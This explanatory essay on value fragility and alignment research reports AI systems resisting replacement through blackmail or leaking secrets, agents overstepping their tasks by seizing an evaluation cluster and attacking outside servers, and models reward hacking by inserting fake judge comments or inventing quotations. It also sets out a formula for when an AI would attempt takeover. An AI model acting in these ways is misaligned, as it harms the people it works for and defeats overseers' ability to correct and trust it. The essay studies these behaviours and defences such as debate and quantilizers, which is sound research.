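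The usual version of the argument implicitly assumes that someone writes down a utility function, gives it to a maximizer and runs it. Anyone who pictures AI this way will conclude that value is fragile. Someone else might conclude that it isn't, because they picture many AI services that spread gradually, with incentives that keep them roughly in line. These two people could still agree on exactly how far the AI's goal is from the intended one.

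Yudkowsky's 2009 essay claims only that a future will be nearly worthless unless something with human-like values steers it. Turner notes that the essay doesn't assume a maximizer. Humanity itself could do the steering. One argument for the claim is that a decent world requires resources, and most other purposes would use those resources differently. Even if the claim is true, predicting disaster requires further premises about who or what will steer the future.

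John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that we can study the fragility of values separately if we ask which kinds of error they are fragile to. He suggested looking at how quickly value falls as the world moves away from the best state in different directions. Suppose, for example, that value near the best state is

U = 100 − 50x² − 0.5y²

where x is how far the air differs from what people can comfortably breathe and y is how far the colour of buildings differs from what they like. An AI whose favourite world is off by 1 in colour costs people half a point. If it is off by 1 in air quality, it costs them 50 points, although the two errors are the same size. And if something prevents the AI from changing the air, its mistaken preference about air does no harm at all.

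Wentworth warned that this kind of model has a long list of problems. But it shows why the third and fourth premises are hard to discuss separately. An error is dangerous only if people care a lot about the thing the AI is wrong about and the AI can change that thing.

### When an AI would try to take control

Value fragility would be a good reason to worry about what an AI would do if it controlled the world. Carlsmith asks whether value fragility is also a reason to expect an AI to try to take control.

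Suppose taking over is so easy that an AI is nearly certain to succeed and has many ways to do it, including one that doesn't conflict with anything else it cares about. Then even a tiny gain is enough reason to take over. If the AI values a future run by people at 99 and a future under its own control at 100, it will take over for the extra point. This reasoning doesn't depend on fragility, because the AI likes the human future almost as much as its own. It could even apply to an AI with excellent values, unless those values include an aversion to taking over, perhaps out of respect for fairness and legitimacy. Carlsmith points to a passage where Yudkowsky describes one route to alignment as building a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and lets nobody stop it. In this scenario the AI takes over whether or not its goal is flawed, and the flaw determines only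 how people fare afterwards.

When taking over is hard, an AI has to consider how much it would lose by failing. Carlsmith lists the factors that matter, and a simple formula can combine them. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt 0. Let B be the value to the AI of the best future in which it doesn't try, and let c be how much it dislikes the things an attempt would involve, such as deceiving people. If its chance of success is p, it will try only if

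p > B + c

| Value of a human-run future to the AI (B) | Chance of success needed if c = 0 | Chance of success needed if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | it never tries |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 6% |

Fragility can apply to an AI's values as well as to people's. A paperclip maximizer would get almost nothing it values from a world optimized for people, just as people would get almost nothing they value from a world optimized for paperclips. If a slightly misaligned AI would also get almost nothing from the human future, its B is close to zero, and even a gamble with a low chance of success is worth taking. Carlsmith suspects that something like this explains why many people in the field expect AIs and humans to be adversaries unless alignment succeeds almost perfectly.

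B might be much higher, though. An AI might get most of what it wants from a small amount of resources, which people could give it. Or it might care mainly about finishing its current task, and so care little about what people do with the distant future. Needing allies could also reduce the gain. If 100 AIs with different goals had to cooperate and then divided the world equally, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would value success at 0.01 instead of 1, so it would have no reason to try if B were 0.02.

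People can also raise B by making credible promises to share power. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make contracts with them. These measures seem promising as long as a takeover would be risky. They would help much less if an AI were certain to succeed, since when p is 1 and c is 0, any B below 1 is too low to deter it.

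The size of p is a separate dispute. Grace argues that people are powerful mostly because they share what they learn, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. But she grants that a large number of AIs might achieve a lot together. The limits of a single AI would offer little reassurance in the near future that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) discuss in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, with billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything.

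### How strongly a capable AI would optimize

Carlsmith also questions whether a powerful AI would optimize to the extreme that the argument requires. On the standard view, any very powerful agent with a goal will optimize to that extreme. He thinks this view may come from picturing a paperclip maximizer, which always wants more, cares about the distant future as much as the present and cares only about outcomes. A real AI might have none of these traits. Some theorists argue that any sophisticated agent will eventually maximize a consistent utility function, because agents with inconsistent preferences undermine their own goals. Carlsmith doesn't think such arguments justify much confidence.

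His example of an AI with slightly wrong concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty illustrates this doubt. Suppose that an assistant's concept of honesty forbids false statements but allows misleading omissions. If someone asks it to summarize a contract, its summary will usually be much the same as an honest assistant's. But if the assistant controlled everything that people in a country read, it could give them a thoroughly false picture of the world without ever telling a lie. The same flaw has a larger effect in the second case because the assistant has more options.

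The example also suggests that an AI could do serious harm without searching for the best possible universe. A lot of power and a mildly convenient omission might be enough. But a misled country is a much smaller loss than a worthless universe, and people might still discover the problem and fix it.

Carlsmith adds that people with superintelligent helpers might optimize the future just as intensely. They probably would if they were sure of their own standards, because a less optimized future would be worse by those standards.

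### Many AIs with different goals

Many people, including one of the commenters on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, think a world with several powerful agents is safer, even if none of them has quite the right values. Carlsmith has looked for a good argument for this and not found one.

Having several agents with different goals might not prevent a catastrophe, because the agents might divide the universe among themselves. One would fill its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, and people would be no better off than with paperclips alone. The agents might also bargain with each other until they acted like a single agent with a mixture of all their goals. If none of the original goals included human welfare, the mixture wouldn't include it either.

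Perhaps competition keeps each agent from getting more than, say, 90 percent of what it could have had alone, and most of the damage comes from the last few percent. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example. Rivals limit what an agent can achieve, but it can still optimize as hard as it likes within those limits. He takes more seriously the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with one another create something healthier than they would if each controlled its own domain, but he doesn't know why the result would be better for a party with no power.

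A commenter suggested that some agents might value one another's independence. Such an agent would want others to run their own part of the world, and might even help them defend it. These values wouldn't be fragile, because each agent's best future would leave room for everyone else's. But this depends on what the agents value, and having more agents doesn't guarantee it. For example, horses stopped being economically useful long ago, but people still keep them because some people like them.

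Having many AIs seems most useful before anyone has taken control. If people still have something to offer or can threaten to switch systems off, rival AIs give them more chances to notice a problem and more allies against any one system. A joint takeover is also less attractive to each participant because, as Carlsmith points out, they would have to divide the gains.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

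*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most forceful recent defence of the premise. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that an AI trained on human writing would care about people at least a little, and that a tiny share of the universe would be plenty for everyone alive. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that a superintelligence could rearrange the world so completely that people would flourish only if its most preferred outcome included flourishing people, since they are not the most efficient way to achieve most other things. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time today needn't be 95 percent nice,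 because it has never had as many options as a superintelligence would.

Small preferences can also distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change some things about humans.

Even a goal like "free people getting what they want" has many possible meanings. An AI might grant every wish, and so end humanity the first time someone wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or give all animals almost the same weight as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations of the many ways an AI's goal could differ from the intended one, not as predictions.

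The more reassuring models, Wang and Huang's model and the household model, both assume that the agent cares about the right thing but not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption. They think an imperfect AI would care about something subtly different, and that giving the wrong thing more weight wouldn't help. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks fragility could be false between two agents if one places some value on how things go by the other's standards, although he agrees that this agent would have to know how to be nice in this way and keep its own preferences from spoiling the result.

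Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could in principle learn to do what people mean without anyone listing everything people want, and they don't claim that it must be given every human value perfectly. They think it matters more in practice that an AI lets people fix their mistakes. They are pessimistic about building an AI that does either with current methods, in a hurry. So even in their view, a slightly wrong goal is fatal mainly because nobody could correct it.

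Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, disagrees with them on this point. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view that alignment is much easier than expected because people "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, likewise says developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models.

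Garriga-Alonso's argument is persuasive for failures that people can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days because users and staff could tell what was wrong. A failure that trains a system to hide its errors is different, because each attempted correction may make the next error harder to find. The accidental penalty on a Google model's reasoning had a similar effect. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks the problem is general. In the lectures he and Wiblin published, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalizing their cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the odds of an AI takeover are roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better.

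Christiano's argument doesn't depend on value fragility. An AI whose goal is high scores might try to take control because people can lower its scores or stop it from cheating, even if it has no plans for the rest of the universe. A small error in training, rewarding what looks good instead of what is good, could therefore lead to takeover.

### Worthless futures and disappointing ones

"Catastrophe" might mean that everyone dies, that the future is worse than if nobody had built the AI, or only that it falls far short of the best possible future. A small error is much more likely to cause a catastrophe in this last sense.

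MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. Even if people had abundance and freedom, a single moral mistake, for instance in how they treat digital minds, could lose most of the value they might have achieved. The argument is easiest to follow if we treat the value of the future as a product of several factors. With ten independent factors, a civilization that gets 90 percent of the way on each achieves 0.9^10, or about 35 percent of the best possible value. With twenty, it achieves about 12 percent. If it does perfectly on nineteen but gets only a tenth of the way on the last, it achieves 10 percent.

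If this is right, value is fragile in one sense even without AI, because people would probably make such mistakes themselves. A slightly misaligned AI that achieved 12 percent of the best future's value would be a disaster compared with that future, but perhaps not compared with what people would have achieved alone. This makes Grace's comparison with other human futures more important. According to Wiblin, MacAskill concludes that we shouldn't aim for a specific utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be.

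The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares has the same ambiguity. Some of its examples are as bad as extinction or worse, but another is a world permanently governed by the values of the 2020s, where a great many people would live tolerable lives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that confining humanity to a millionth of the universe, however happily, would be a cosmic tragedy. Many people who fear for their children's lives would accept that outcome with relief. Evidence that nearly right values lead to a disappointing future therefore doesn't support the claim that they lead to death.

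How bad an outcome is also depends on what people value. Carlsmith notes that people who care mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, since it would contain very little suffering. The near misses that Tomasik describes would be far worse for them.

### What low risk today shows

Flawed goals haven't caused a catastrophe so far, but whether this counts against the fourth premise depends on why the risk has been low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, partly because they are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and partly because severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards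 would prevent catastrophic harm.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

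If METR is right, the safety of present systems is weak evidence about the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a flawed goal to become disastrous only when an AI has far more options, and Grace expects a nearly right goal to remain tolerable even then. On both views, an AI that can't take over will leave people in charge. Christiano's lectures describe a recent incident that comes closer to a real test. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating took over the computer cluster that ran the evaluation. Christiano thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to gain full control.

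The limits on capability may also be temporary. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a related METR study that found AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The article adds that many premises behind the most alarming forecasts are still hotly contested, and that most people who worry about extreme risks expect them to be years away, not months.

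Faster development weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument if people can't speed up their corrections to match. His argument could still hold, since AI could also help people find and fix flaws, and progress can be fast without any one model gaining a decisive advantage. Outsiders can't check how much the work has sped up, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the METR study, saying that it could help competitors.

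## Making the intended goal easier to learn

If people may not have time to correct a powerful AI, getting its goal nearly right from the start matters more. Some researchers therefore target the argument's first two premises by trying to convey the goal with less error, or to choose a goal that takes less information to convey.

### Better supervision of hard tasks

With reward modelling, designers don't have to write the goal down, but the method fails when people can't judge what they are comparing, as when the claw only seemed to be holding the ball. In 2018 researchers proposed ways to extend people's judgment. Jan Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person or a weaker AI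 decides who is right.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) takes a third approach by breaking tasks into smaller ones. Someone who couldn't secure a large computer network might still be able to divide the job into handling attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two. They could also say whether a single line in a log looked suspicious. People first demonstrate tasks that small, and the AI learns to do them. People then split slightly larger tasks into pieces the AI can already solve. The AI trains on the combined answers to learn to do the larger tasks directly, and the process repeats.

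OpenAI tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The system never saw a correct answer to a whole problem, but it did about as well as one trained on correct answers. However, the experiments used a simple algorithm in place of the person, and these problems are easy to split up. In a task that is harder to split up, a mistake in one round could spread to the next, because each round builds on earlier answers.

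Recent experiments have mostly tested debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, which judged whether each final answer was correct but could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. In the ordinary setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate setup, the model being trained also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. In both setups, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

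The critic prevented the model from learning to fool the judge. Without a critic, the model inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training it was doing this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
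| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% | declines |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% | holds steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | (used as a ceiling) |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's unaided answers and the correct ones. Two percentage points isn't much, and the steadiness is probably more valuable, because in a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

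The critic could also cheat. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. When they used an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them, though letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Debate may also work less well on questions of value, where a persuasive argument is harder to check than a calculation.

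*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge decide whether a solver's answer is right. On code and logic problems, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only from the solver. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

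Debate seems to help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, before and after reading a debate. About half began with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help. This is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop might have been chance.

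### Revising the goal during use

Better supervision doesn't help with things that nobody thought to include in the goal. If people can revise the goal while the AI is working, they can add these things later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of incomplete proxies so that people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off.

In the worst case, this achieves nothing, because an AI might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The safest policy would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as necessary to raise one that the proxy covers.

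People then need to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the value of a small increase divided by the resources it uses. By Theorem 3, if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises the true value. An efficient AI moves resources only from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

In the recommendation system, the higher an attribute already is, the more attention it takes to raise it further, so extra attention raises the lowest attributes the most. Suppose that revenue and engagement have reached 7 while diversity and well-being have fallen to 1, for a total of 16. A little extra attention now raises diversity or well-being seven times as much as it would raise revenue or engagement. The designers change the proxy to diversity plus well-being, and the system starts to shift attention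 back to them. When those two are back at 3, the total is 18.8. When all four attributes are at 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. If the system goes past that point, the designers can switch the proxy back. If they had kept the original proxy throughout, the total would have fallen to 14.1.

The proof assumes that people know which attributes matter most at each moment, that the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often they revise the proxy, and that it doesn't interfere with the revisions. If the system could get from 5 to its final state between two revisions, the total would fall to 14.1 before anyone acted. The example also assumes that diversity is as easy to restore as it was to lose. The experiment on X suggests that some kinds of damage are harder to reverse, since switching off the algorithm didn't undo its effects.

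Revising a goal is easier if people know where to look for errors. One method is *active querying*, in which the system asks people about the cases where their answer would change its behaviour most. In the call centre, the reward model overrated a single recording out of 10,000. If the manager checked 1,000 recordings at random, she would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it. If the system instead asked about the recording with the highest score, she would find the error on the first try. This also points people to the errors that optimization is most likely to exploit. It still relies on their judgment, so it would not have helped with the claw.

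### Explaining the goal

A model that already knows a lot about human values can learn its goal partly from a written description, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers have usually taught such descriptions by training models on examples of the behaviour the documents describe, but the same examples can fit more than one goal.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this by training two copies of a small language model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second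 expressed more pro-American political opinions. This is the problem of inferring Sam's preferences from Sam's behaviour, except that here the documents supply the missing assumption.

Li and colleagues then used the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. They taught two models a document that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The models then trained on ordinary conversations that fitted the document. These are the rates of harmful behaviour:

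| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Explanations therefore help partly by reducing the number of examples needed.

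Li and colleagues also compared three documents with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 misinterpreted its own rules to justify harmful actions 20 percent of the time. Subrules reduced this to 12 percent and explanations to 2 percent.

Anthropic found similar effects in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

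A set of examples without any such situations worked even better. In these, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on them reduced the rate to about 1 percent, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the earlier kind of example needed. The reasoning in the advice seems to have been essential. Claude had revised each response to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

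However, Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this by teaching a model a constitution and then rewarding it for breaking the rules. It learned to break them, and whether the constitution had given reasons made little difference. When it gave harmful answers, its written reasoning usually argued that the rules didn't apply. The original model, which hadn't been taught the constitution, did this much less often after the same reward training. Better reasons might have worked better, since the ones used were rather odd. One version of the constitution, for example, justified honesty and avoiding harm by appealing to American interests. Together, the results suggest that explanations help a model interpret examples that leave its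 goal unclear, but do much less when a reward consistently favours the wrong behaviour.

### Following instructions

Developers could also choose a simpler target than the whole of human values. An AI that follows instructions only has to work out what people want from it now, and they can tell it more as circumstances change.

Designers could provide far less information in advance if people could identify safe outcomes as situations arise. In the simplified version of the model by Marklund and colleagues, designers needed about 4 million bits because they had to write the goal before anyone knew which of a million drawers would be open. If people could wait until the drawer was open and then point to a safe outcome inside it, about 10 bits would be enough. This would require people to recognize a safe outcome and the AI to wait for their choice.

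The usual objection is that instructions also need interpretation. Russell's imaginary AI followed the instruction to cure cancer quickly, and the operator who hung up on everyone followed the instruction to keep calls short. To rule out these readings, an AI would need to know about most of what people care about, so the complexity of human values is still a problem.

An obedient AI would only need to *know* what people care about, and language models already know much of this. If it misunderstood an instruction, people could correct it with another, whereas an AI with a mistaken view of what is good might see the correction as a mistake. This argument seems right, but it assumes that training has taught the AI to do what people mean, and not just to look as if it does.

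An AI can also understand an instruction and find a reason to ignore it. Khursheed and colleagues mention two recent incidents of this general kind. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was outside the task. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

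Obedience isn't enough on its own because some instructions are harmful. Developers have to specify whose instructions count, what to do when they conflict and which ones to refuse. Each of these decisions puts some human values back into the goal. A full specification of "follow instructions" is therefore much longer than the phrase suggests, though it is probably still easier to write than a description of an ideal world.

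### Controlling what a model learns from flawed data

Sometimes developers know that their training data teach an unwanted behaviour but can't easily fix the data. They can instead use *inoculation prompting*, which means explicitly asking for that behaviour in the training instructions and removing the request after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. But when they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general.

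The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. A model told during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant still learned to write insecure code but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the technique to reward hacking. They trained a small model on programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. When the training instructions asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

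The technique also made models less likely to agree with users' mistakes, write abusive replies or rely on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Its effect can depend on the wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues found that the best instructions were usually those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training, which gives developers a way to choose between them.

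However, some of the misbehaviour may be hidden rather than gone. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisited the experiment in which users asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training requests. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. Other inoculated models misbehaved after innocent instructions, such as to be truthful.

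The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved well under innocent instructions, but it still gave misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time when given the original inoculation prompt, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's responses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer variant meant to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing an invented word, but misbehaviour often returned when the researchers replaced the word with English synonyms. Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation may still be worth using, provided developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that it worked.

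Inoculation requires developers to know what unwanted lesson the data contain. Stuart Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation* aims to detect automatically when training data fit more than one goal. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. An algorithm called ACE explores levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there, and looks for goals that fit the training data equally well but differ on the new levels. The agent can then pursue both goals to be safe, or show a person an example of success under each and ask which is correct.

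The ACE experiments compared trained agents with one that moved right and jumped at random. An ordinary trained agent got the coin somewhat more often than the random agent. The agent that pursued both goals had twice the ordinary agent's advantage over the random one, and the agent that asked one question had more than four times that advantage. ACE also separated expression from colour in pictures where every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one, although colour is a much simpler feature for a network to learn.

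This uses human feedback very efficiently. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining goals, 20 answers would be enough to choose one from a million. But the right goal has to be among the candidates, and people have to be able to tell the candidates apart. That is easy with a smile and a red bar, but the examples for "help the user" and "appear to help the user" might look exactly the same.

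### Whether optimization can exploit the remaining error

Even a large improvement in accuracy might not make a goal safer to optimize. In the call centre, one overrated recording was enough to make the operator hang up on everyone, and any of these methods can leave a similar error in place.

Fixing one error can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a small language model for long answers, since reward models tend to overrate length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. With the same training but no penalty, its confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The penalty apparently led the model to exploit a different bias in the reward model.

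Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or one that goes too far. This holds even if developers know the true value of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in what a model writes after optimizing the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had shifted.

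One recommendation is to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure not only the correctness of the resulting answers but also features such as length, confidence and flattery. This would have caught the overconfident model. But developers have to decide in advance which features to measure, so they could still miss a bias that nobody has thought of.

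## Making systems that tolerate errors in their goals

Better supervision and clearer explanations can reduce the error in a goal, but they don't eliminate it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues treat *error tolerance* as a separate research direction, which aims to build systems that avoid serious harm even if their goal is slightly wrong. Some of these designs limit how hard a system optimizes, and others try to ensure that people can correct it. Taylor and colleagues say that neither kind of design should depend on the system being ignorant of a fact it could discover, or on its failing to think of some strategy.

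### Quantilizers

If an agent maximizes its proxy, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an alternative that its researcher Jessica Taylor invented, the *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. It ranks these plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

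Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so that they add up to 1. Its own probability of choosing a plan, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

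The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the person it is based on. The proxy doesn't appear in the bound, so this holds no matter how bad the proxy is.

The railway junction example shows how useful this is. A crash initially had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the proxy wrongly gave it the highest score.

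| q | Chance of a crash | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.000001 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.000003 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |

A very lenient quantilizer does almost as well as possible here, because one of the three common settings is excellent. Quantilizers would be much less useful if good plans were rare, because the same cap applies to them. If a person would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million.

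No other method gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the same proxy score. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a method made any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan, which would break the guarantee. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under this cap because it gives the top plans as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none. Adding a bonus for familiar plans and then choosing the plan with the highest total doesn't give this protection, because all the probability still goes to one plan.

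A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n sampling approximates one without any extra training. A reply can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its original probability. Taking the best of 100 replies from a trusted model therefore gives the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the cap helps only with replies that were very rare to begin with. In the earlier example of three replies, the worst one had a 2 percent chance on each draw, so the cap for 100 draws would be 200 percent and have no effect.

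The guarantee also requires that the effects missing from the proxy are never good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it fails if they can also be very good. Suppose half of a doctor's habits do hidden good worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden harm worth 1,000. The doctor's net hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. In this situation, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

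Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards. An agent that maximized the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned only from the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy, and they beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the guarantee holds.

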